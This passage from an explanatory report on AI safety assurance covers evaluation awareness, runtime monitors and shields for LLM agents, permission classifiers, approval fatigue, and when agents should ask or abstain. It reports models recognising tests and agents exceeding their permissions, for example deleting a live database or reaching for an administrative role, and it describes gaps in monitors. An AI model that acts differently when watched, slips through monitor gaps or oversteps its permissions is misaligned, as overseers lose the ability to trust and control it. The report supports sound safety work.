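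Another problem is that a system may behave differently because it is being tested. In the best-known case, Volkswagen engineers deliberately wrote software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the diesel exhaust only then. Training can produce a similar rule without anyone intending it, as in the key-value store that regenerated predictable test values instead of storing them. Language models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

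A model that can recognise a test may not behave better in one, but the possibility undermines the statistics, because the rule of three requires the trials to be a fair sample of later use. If a model acts safely whenever it notices a test, even a million trials that it recognises cannot show how often it causes harm at other times. Developers can build tests from real requests, with realistic files and tools, and compare the results with what happens after release. If harm is more common in use than the test results suggested, developers learn that the tests were a poor guide only after users have been harmed.

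## The view that systems should be watched and limited while they run

In what engineers call runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether a system's next action would cross a limit and, if so, blocks it or switches to a backup. The monitor responds to the current situation, whereas test records come from past conditions and past versions of the system. This means nobody has to predict how often a car will meet a stopped truck or an agent will misread an order.

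The main argument for this view is that checking an action is often much easier than choosing one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one safely if they add a small verified component. This component lets the fast program only rearrange the items, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

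The same reasoning applies to a learned controller that nobody can verify. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the safety check gets no harder as the main controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. A new software release starts with almost no test record, but it would have the full protection of an existing monitor from its first day. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and see runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

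### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, has a complex controller, a simple trusted backup and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A monitor often cannot determine whether a steering command is good, so Sha's rule is to reject any command that might take the machine to a state from which the backup could not recover, and to accept all others.

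Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup does nothing except brake. It takes 0.5 seconds to act and then slows the car by 6 m/s². The car covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres before the brakes take effect and 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres in all. At any speed v, the distance d to the obstacle must satisfy

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12

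The backup must take over while the car still has this distance left, so the monitor has to predict where the car will be at the next check. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the obstacle is 94 metres away. If the controller holds the car's speed, the car will be 91 metres away at the next check and will need 90 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the car will be 90.99 metres away and will need 91.10 metres, so the monitor switches control to the backup.

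The monitor must keep the car in states from which the backup can still stop it, which is a stricter requirement than not touching the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Which states are safe depends on assumptions about the car and the road. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 165 metres to stop, and a monitor that allowed 90 would act far too late. Designers can assume the worst braking they expect, but the monitor will then step in earlier than necessary on dry roads.

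*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup can keep the system safe or make it safe again, not that it match the main controller. For example, a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had understood for decades. Sha writes that the main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the second can handle. Engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup always runs on time.

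Even the backup can be a learned system if a monitor checks its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In this design, the backup keeps proposing plans for reaching safety, and the system stores the latest one that passes the check. If the next plan fails, the system follows the stored one. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

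Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it regains control once the system is safe and stable. A monitor that returns control too early may switch back and forth, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. Other designs avoid abrupt switches by changing each command only as much as safety requires, so a car might brake lightly at first instead of fully at the last moment.

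### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a runtime monitor that has already saved lives. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the monitor took over from a human pilot, who had the role of the unverified controller. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots.

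The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In one study a pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. Researchers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

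Keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground is a task unusually well suited to a monitor. The danger is easy to define, the aircraft carries a map of the terrain, and the same manoeuvre works in nearly every case. Designers of other systems may prefer a different balance between false alarms and missed dangers. Lift doors, for example, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

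### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may do something dangerous before it learns not to. A shield prevents this by removing unsafe actions from the system's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to compute a shield automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the environment.

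Suppose a robot moves along a loading dock that ends in a drop. Its maximum speed is three squares per step. At each step it can speed up by one, keep its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves that many squares. A program works backwards from the drop and marks the states from which the robot cannot avoid falling. A robot with speed 2 and no squares left will fall, because even after slowing down it must move one more square. A robot with speed 3 and two squares left can slow down and stay on the dock for one more step, but it reaches the edge with speed 2, so it will fall too. The program keeps marking states from which every action leads to a fall or to a marked state, until it finds no more.

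The shield then removes any action that leads to a fall or a marked state. At speed 2 with three squares left, speeding up would bring the robot to the edge at speed 3, so the shield removes that choice but still lets the robot keep its speed or slow down. If the floor may be slippery, the program models the floor as an opponent and removes any action that could have an unsafe outcome. If each move might carry the robot one square farther than intended, slowing down is the only choice left in this example.

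The shield works with any learner because its calculation does not depend on how the learner chooses actions. It also improved learning in most of the experiments. But someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls this unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment.

### A deletion rule in temporal logic

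An agent that manages files has no stopping distance, so its limits are mostly rules about which actions may follow which. Temporal logic is a notation for such statements about order and time. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use it to express the requirement that someone approves a destructive action beforehand. For deletions, the rule can take the form

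□ ∀x (delete(x) → ⧫ approved(x))

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", ∀x means "for every object x", the arrow means "implies", and ⧫ means "at this point or an earlier one". The formula therefore means that whenever the agent deletes an object, someone must already have approved the deletion of that same object. The same x appears in both the deletion and the approval so that a user's approval to delete one old copy doesn't count as approval to delete all five.

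A program can turn this formula into a monitor, because the only part of the past that matters is which objects the user has approved. The monitor starts with an empty list, adds an object at each approval and consults the list before each deletion:

| Event | Approved objects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for old copies | None | Allowed |
| The user approves deleting copy 3 | Copy 3 | Recorded |
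| The agent calls the delete tool on copy 3 | Copy 3 | Allowed |
| The agent calls the delete tool on copy 4 | Copy 3 | Blocked |

Writing the rule out also reveals choices that are easy to miss in ordinary language. If someone later creates a new file called copy 3, the old approval still covers it unless the designers remove each object from the list after its deletion. They can also make approvals expire. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule requiring consent within the previous 24 hours, and their monitor accepted a data export 12 hours after consent but flagged one after 48 hours.

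Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. An agent that must confirm every refund, for example, has not broken the rule as long as it can still send the confirmation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that treats such a duty as pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still does not act. ContrAgent also keeps running totals and can compare amounts with a limit, so it can block a $50 refund when the limit is $42.

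### Tests on language-model agents

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service work in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Some of its tasks are permitted under the written procedures and others are forbidden. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each area, with one of three safeguards or none:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
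|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The monitor prevented nearly all the violations and reduced useful work by about one percentage point. Most of that loss came from healthcare, where the agent could have tried another way after a block but did not. With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Xiao and colleagues also replayed runs by 23 models to look for false alarms. The monitor flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the model with the most false alarms.

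These results show how well a monitor works when someone has already written down the right rules. SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form that the team could convert directly. Real policies can contain rules that nobody would want to enforce so strictly. In another benchmark, 97 to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn.

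*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from manuals written in ordinary language. One of its examples forbids an agent to book a trip before checking the distance for that route. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and a program then works out which tool calls are unsafe, much as for the robot on the dock, with the agent and its environment as the two players. The shield also suggests a permitted next step, because agents that receive only refusals tend to repeat the blocked call.

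The team ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the manual every time. On four sets of 43 to 57 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved by 14 to 27 percentage points, for example from 34 to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 3 to 14 points. Standard errors were about 7 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. This measure combines compliance with completion, so it does not show separately how many violations the shield prevented and how many tasks it kept the agent from completing.

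Even with the shield, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded five times out of five on only 40% of retail tasks. The translation from the manual can be wrong, and a language model still has to interpret some of the tool results. Several members of the team built the benchmark behind these figures, though the shield also produced large gains on a second benchmark.

Kekatos and colleagues obtained much weaker results because their data lacked the facts their rules needed. They applied a standard monitor to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, using five general rules of the form "a risky action needs earlier approval". The monitor flagged 71.8% of 483 harmful sequences in one benchmark, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs in another. None of the 6,899 runs in the second benchmark contained an approval, because the user gave one instruction at the start and had no chance to respond after that. The rules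 therefore flagged every risky type of action, including payments the user had asked for.

When the monitor used more context, flagging only payments to recipients who did not appear in the account's earlier records, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of harmful runs fell from 79% to 70%. That is still far too many false alarms for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for a person to review. By contrast, in a customer-service benchmark where agents had to ask before making changes, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before the change. A monitor of this kind therefore needs a process that lets users give approval, as well as a rule that requires it.

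### Leaving the operational design domain

A monitor can directly measure many of the conditions in a driverless car's operational design domain, such as rainfall and how far the sensors can see. Some detectors try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is harder.

A car can sometimes leave its domain without having to make an emergency stop. Suppose fog cuts the range at which the car in the braking example can detect an obstacle to 60 metres. The car needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but at 24 m/s it needs 12 + 48 = 60, so the monitor can lower its speed limit and let it continue. If the fog thickens, the car can slow down further, leave the road at the next safe place or ask remote staff for help. Designers have to plan these steps in advance, because a warning is of little use if the car has no safe way to respond.

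In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) tried to compute the response while the system runs. They simulated an autonomous ship among other vessels. They described its domain by the density of each of two types of vessel (none, low or high) and the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 18 situations. Test data supply the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. During the voyage, their system, SAVE, updates these probabilities and recalculates the risk. If the risk exceeds a limit, SAVE rules out the most dangerous situations one at a time until the remaining plan meets the limit, and the ship makes a crash stop instead of entering them.

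In each of 20 simulated cases that took the ship outside its domain, the original controller broke at least one requirement. SAVE avoided a violation in 14 cases and found no safe controller in the other six. The requirements were very loose, since the ship met one of them whenever its chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations was below 95%. The experiment therefore demonstrates a way to adapt a controller but does not show that the ship would be safe.

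### What a monitor can miss

A monitor enforces only the rules its designers gave it. The braking monitor would let a car drive through a puddle and soak pedestrians, because doing so does not affect the stopping distance. Rules for agents have similar gaps. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, 136 of the 483 harmful sequences ended in actions that none of the five general rules covered, such as changes to a calendar.

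Like the system it watches, a monitor can lack information. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but call for different decisions, no monitor with that view can be right about both. Suppose a user approves deleting a database, and the log records "database approved" without specifying whether the user meant the test copy or the live system. The monitor can allow both deletions or block both, but it cannot allow only the one the user wanted. Recording the full name of the database would solve this, but an agent's statement that the user has approved the action would not, because the agent may have misunderstood.

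Ferrando also sets out the conditions under which a block prevents harm. Every action with an effect must pass through the monitor, which must reject every unsafe one, and the block must work even if the monitor fails. The system must also check and carry out each action before checking the next. If two agents each request a $30 refund under a shared limit of $50, and the monitor checks both requests before either refund goes through, it may approve both, for a total of $60.

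When a monitor fails, it is usually right to block an agent from deleting a file, since the file can be deleted later. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not take control if one of its supporting systems fails, because a recovery based on a wrong attitude reading could fly a working aircraft into the ground.

Some situations have no safe fallback. A car that detects an obstacle too late will hit it whichever controller is in charge, and stopping can be dangerous, as it was for the Waymo car that halted on a freeway just past an entrance ramp. Similarly, if a monitor stops a software agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, the records may be incomplete in both. Engineers can reduce such cases by placing the check before the operation starts.

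### Approval by habit

Many agents ask a person for permission before each risky action, as a last safeguard. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. High approval rates do not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless, but an experiment in the same report is stronger evidence of it.

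An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Even so, the decline fits the idea that people come to approve requests by habit.

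Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a language model that checks actions and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked 89% of the same commands, and performance did not decline over a session. Real accidents are harder to recognise than commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not give permission to overwrite its shared history.

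The earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Even that low rate can produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones, because harmless actions greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the classifier stops 83. It also stops about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is justified. These errors are tolerable because a block does not end the session. The agent usually finds another way to do the task, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

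### Reversible actions, narrow permissions and backups

Supporters of runtime assurance reply that a monitor does not have to be perfect if its mistakes are easy to undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check by the classifier, because developers can inspect and undo the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions. Similarly, a delete tool can move files to a holding area for 30 days, so that somebody who finds that the wrong copy was deleted can restore it in a few minutes. Developers can then focus the monitor on actions that nobody can undo.

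Narrow permissions reduce the number of decisions a monitor has to get right. The agent at PocketOS, for example, could not have deleted the live database without access to it. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it, but if the agent's account had been unable to grant that role, the error would have been harmless even if the classifier had missed it. Narrow permissions are inconvenient because someone has to set them up and extend them when the work changes. Many users avoid this by granting broad permissions, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

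Backups limit the damage when both the permissions and the monitor fail. If an agent attempts 12 wrong deletions a year and the monitor misses one in six, two get through. If restoring from a backup fails one time in 20, the company permanently loses data about once in ten years. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. At PocketOS they did not, because deleting the database also deleted the backups. Sha requires that faults in the complex software not reach the backup controller, and the same requirement applies to stored data.

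None of this helps once a customer has read an email or a pedestrian has been injured. For high-stakes software changes, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. They may do this better if they receive fewer requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. The difference suggests that people look more carefully at a few large decisions than at many small ones, though plans may also contain more to object to.

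## The view that a system should ask or hold back when unsure

Proofs, tests and monitors all depend on someone having anticipated a danger or a condition that signals it. The system itself may notice a gap in its information that nobody foresaw. An agent told to delete "the old copy" can stop and ask when it finds five old copies, even if no rule mentions the folder. The agent can also learn from the answer which copy to delete, which it would not learn if a monitor only blocked the deletion.

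Supporters of this view therefore want the system to ask when somebody can answer, and otherwise to choose a safer action or none. This is difficult because the system must first detect that it is missing information.

### When asking is better than guessing

Suppose a system's best guess is right with probability p. Success is worth b, a wrong action costs H, and asking costs c in delay and the user's time. If the answer is always correct, asking is worth b − c. Acting on the guess is worth pb − (1 − p)H on average. Asking is better when

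b − c > pb − (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

(1 − p)(b + H) > c

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss, which includes both the harm and the lost benefit of success. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and H = 1, the system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake, 1 − p, exceeds 5%. If H is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A system that is 99% sure should therefore rename a file without asking but check before it deletes a database.

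The assumption that the answer is always correct matters a great deal. If the answer is right only with probability q, the condition becomes

(q − p)(b + H) > c

With q = 0.95 and H = 1, the system should ask only when its doubt exceeds 10%. With H = 1,000, asking is worth 0.95 − 50 − 0.1 = −49.15, far worse than doing nothing. In that case, the system should act on its guess if its doubt is below about 0.1% and otherwise hold back.

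### Acting only above a confidence threshold

The simplest way to apply the rule is abstention, in which the system acts if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise asks or declines. This assumes that the confidence is calibrated, meaning that actions taken with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Calibration can fail, especially on unfamiliar inputs, and an overconfident system will act when it should ask.

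A threshold for single actions also gives little assurance about a whole task. A robot that makes 50 independent movements, each with a 99% chance of being right, gets all of them right only about 61% of the time. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) instead set the threshold using the results of complete tasks. They studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small added network estimates how much each planned movement differs from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above the threshold, an expert controls the robot for that step.

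To choose the threshold, they run a set of practice tasks with each candidate and count the failures. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 20%, and there are 100 practice tasks. A system with a true failure rate of 20% would have just under a 5% chance of failing 13 or fewer tasks, so a single candidate could pass with 13 failures. With ten candidates, one might pass by luck, so each must meet a standard ten times stricter, which allows only nine failures. Among the thresholds that pass, they pick the one with the fewest requests for help.

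In simulation, this raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points for three models, which made requests at 21 to 49% of decision points. For the model that asked most, success rose from 62.8 to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from choosing when to ask. A threshold based on the spread of the model's own probabilities led to more requests and less success.

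However, the success targets were modest. On the longest tasks, this model aimed for 40% and reached 42.7%, with expert help at two-thirds of decision points. The expert was another trained model, so the experiment did not include human delays and mistakes. The guarantee also applies only to tasks like those in the practice set. Liu and colleagues store the expert's corrections as examples for the robot, which reduced its requests over time, but they must reset the threshold with new tasks after each update.

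### Conformal prediction for robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the confidence is poorly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots in a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the method adds "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then narrows the list. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks a person if several do.

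Suppose the developers have 99 practice scenarios and know the right option in each. They score each scenario by subtracting the model's confidence in the right option from 1, so a high score means low confidence in the right option. For a target of 85%, they take the 85th smallest score. A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its score has an 85% chance of being no higher than that 85th score.

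If the 85th score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. Suppose someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that bowl stays on the list, so the robot acts without asking.

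The guarantee requires new scenarios to resemble the practice ones and people to answer correctly, and it covers only the choice of a plan. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was to choose an acceptable plan in 85% of cases. The robot did so in 87% but completed only 76% of tasks. It asked for help in 67% of cases, and without help it completed 51% of tasks. A weak model can meet the target by asking more often. When Ren and colleagues substituted a model whose answers were biased towards certain letters, planning success stayed at 87%, but the robot would have needed help 86% of the time.

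The target also counts all mistakes equally. If 15% of choices may be wrong, the guarantee allows these to be the cases with the metal bowl. A developer could set a stricter target for dangerous actions, but the 0.01% in the earlier example would require at least 9,999 practice scenarios, which would take about 37 hours to label at the pace Ren and colleagues report for simple tasks. The robot would then have to keep every option that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring right answer in the whole set, so it would probably ask very often.

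Later work has confirmed that over-asking is a problem. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested conformal thresholds on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, with a target of missing no more than 20% of the steps where it needed help. In familiar conditions, one version met this target by catching 82% of those steps, but only about a third of its requests were necessary. A small network that examined how uncertainty changed within each movement caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were necessary. However, it lacked the conformal method's guarantee on missed steps, and training it required an expert to label every step. When objects or their positions changed, the conformal guarantee no longer applied, and all the methods did worse.

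Other researchers try to improve the model before they calibrate it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a planner to need help less often after calibration. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) restructures the model's reasoning so that it gives real weight to the possibility that none of the options is right. Both papers report fewer requests for help.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A system can be confident in its plan and still cause harm if its objective leaves that harm out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a system should treat the objective it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the objective does not cover.

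Inverse reward design asks which true objectives could have led the designer to write the stated one. It assumes that

P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × V)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". V measures how well a robot following the stated objective would do in the training environment, judged by the true objective, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. An objective that rewards walking on grass is an unlikely candidate, because the stated objective would have produced bad results by that standard. But the training environment had no lava, so "lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible" explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot should remain unsure about lava while trusting what the objective implies about grass.

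This uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Suppose a shortcut crosses two squares of lava and saves time worth 5 points. The robot considers each square equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximised its average score would take the shortcut. A risk-averse robot considers the worst case, a net loss of 15 points, and goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan like this, including maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole route.

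The method can also help when two clues disagree for the first time. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, two sensors always agreed in training, but now one classifies some squares as grass and the other classifies them as the target. The robot heads for a target that both sensors identify. A car that applied the method to cones and arrow trucks would not assume that a lane with only one of them was open.

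This works only if the system knows a good deal about its own design. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the inference assumes knowledge of the stated objective, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and how an objective leads to behaviour. The system must also know which situations the designer considered. If a car's tests included puddles and pedestrians but nobody noticed the splashing, the car would infer that its designers did not mind it. Computing the probabilities exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every alternative objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that even the approximate version does not scale to large, complex settings. A risk-averse system may also refuse to enter anything new, including a freshly paved road.

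More recently, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true objective as unknown to the agent and too complex for anyone to write down exactly.

### Penalties for changing the environment

A system can try to disturb its surroundings as little as possible instead of inferring what people want. It subtracts a penalty from its score for changes that its task does not require. The main problem is how to measure a change, because a system that treated every change as equally bad could hardly do anything.

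Relative reachability, a method from 2019, penalizes a system according to how many states it can no longer reach. Suppose a room has a door that may be open or closed and a vase that may be intact or broken, which makes four possible states. A robot that opens the door can close it again and still reach all four, so it gets no penalty. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If driving through the vase saves time worth 0.3 points, the robot will go around it. But if the designers give the penalty half as much weight, it falls to 0.25 and the robot breaks the vase.

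The result also depends on the baseline the system compares the room with. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the robot may be penalized for changes that people make and rewarded for undoing them. Another baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing, which has to be predicted. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that neither baseline accounts for what people want, so the system may avoid harmless side effects along with harmful ones. They also report that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond simple grid worlds.

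Later methods generalise the idea. Attainable utility measures how an action changes the system's ability to pursue a range of other objectives, and another method rewards the system for keeping future tasks possible. A different approach, also from 2019, infers people's preferences from the state of the room. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful not to knock it over. But the robot can draw that conclusion only if it knows how easily vases break and how people move around the room.

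These penalties depend on the system's description of the world. If the car's model has no variable for whether a pedestrian is wet, soaking one does not count as a change. Even with such a variable, the car could still go everywhere it could before, so a penalty on lost abilities might be close to zero.

Some systems both limit what they change and ask questions. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent first looks for a plan that leaves alone every feature it is unsure about. If it finds none, it asks a person which of a few selected features it may change. A later version stops if it cannot avoid a side effect, which is safe for a cleaning robot but of little use if the task has to be done.

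### Learning side effects from feedback

People can also tell a system about side effects after they occur. In a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the system learns a penalty for each side effect from human feedback and then plans again, with its assigned task still taking priority. The designers set a slack, which is how much performance the system may give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes, the car chooses the route with the least splashing among those that take no more than 22 minutes.

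The car can learn to avoid splashing people without a model of water or clothing, as long as it can recognise the conditions that lead to complaints. But it can learn this only after somebody has been splashed, and it may need many complaints. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. Feedback can also be late or biased. If a pedestrian complains an hour later, the company must work out which car and which puddle were involved. People who never complain do not affect what the system learns.

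Sometimes a user can prevent the harm more easily than the system can learn about it. If a robot dirties a rug when it pushes boxes across the room, the owner can roll up the rug. This works even if the robot has no concept of rugs, but the owner has to know about the problem and be able to change the room.

### What agents do when instructions are incomplete

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether software agents ask when they should. It uses 48 tasks adapted from two existing benchmarks, including setting up folder permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones. The goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous in three of the incomplete versions and missing in the other three.

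In one task, for example, the complete instruction is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to provide "a suitable summary", and the version without a goal identifies the file but not what to do with it. A sales task leaves out context, including which data source is authoritative. A scheduling task leaves out a ban on opening protected profiles and credentials.

Huang and colleagues tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Each combination attempted every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the original constraints, whether or not the agent had seen them. A run had to be both complete and compliant to count as a success.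 A language model identified the runs in which an agent asked for information, and the researchers audited its labels.

| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
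| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals reduced completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points but had little effect on compliance. Unclear constraints reduced compliance by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. With unclear context, agents used about 174,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 for complete instructions, perhaps because they searched possible sources. The constraint results are the most worrying for safety because a user who receives the finished work may not know that the agent broke a rule.

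Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually counted as failing the task. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Success would have nearly tripled on tasks with missing goals, but average compliance on tasks with unclear constraints would have risen by only 4.5 points, to 30.1%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes complete answers and ignores any violation that occurred before the question.

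The design exaggerates some of these effects. An agent that isn't told the goal can complete the intended task only by guessing it. In the scheduling example, the version without constraints also includes an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. The hidden rule forbids using that material, but the tool descriptions no longer mark it as sensitive. An agent that opens it is following its instructions, so the 4.7% compliance rate is a poor measure of how careful agents are.

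How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and 8.5 to 10.7% in the others. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. Codex had the highest measured success rate, at 22.2% compared with 19.9% for NullClaw, but the estimated rates if questions had been answered were 29.6% for Codex and 36.0% for NullClaw. A test that leaves questions unanswered can therefore make the more cautious system look worse. But agents in NullClaw also asked more often when the instructions were complete, by about 6 percentage points.

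### Limits that the agent does not know exist

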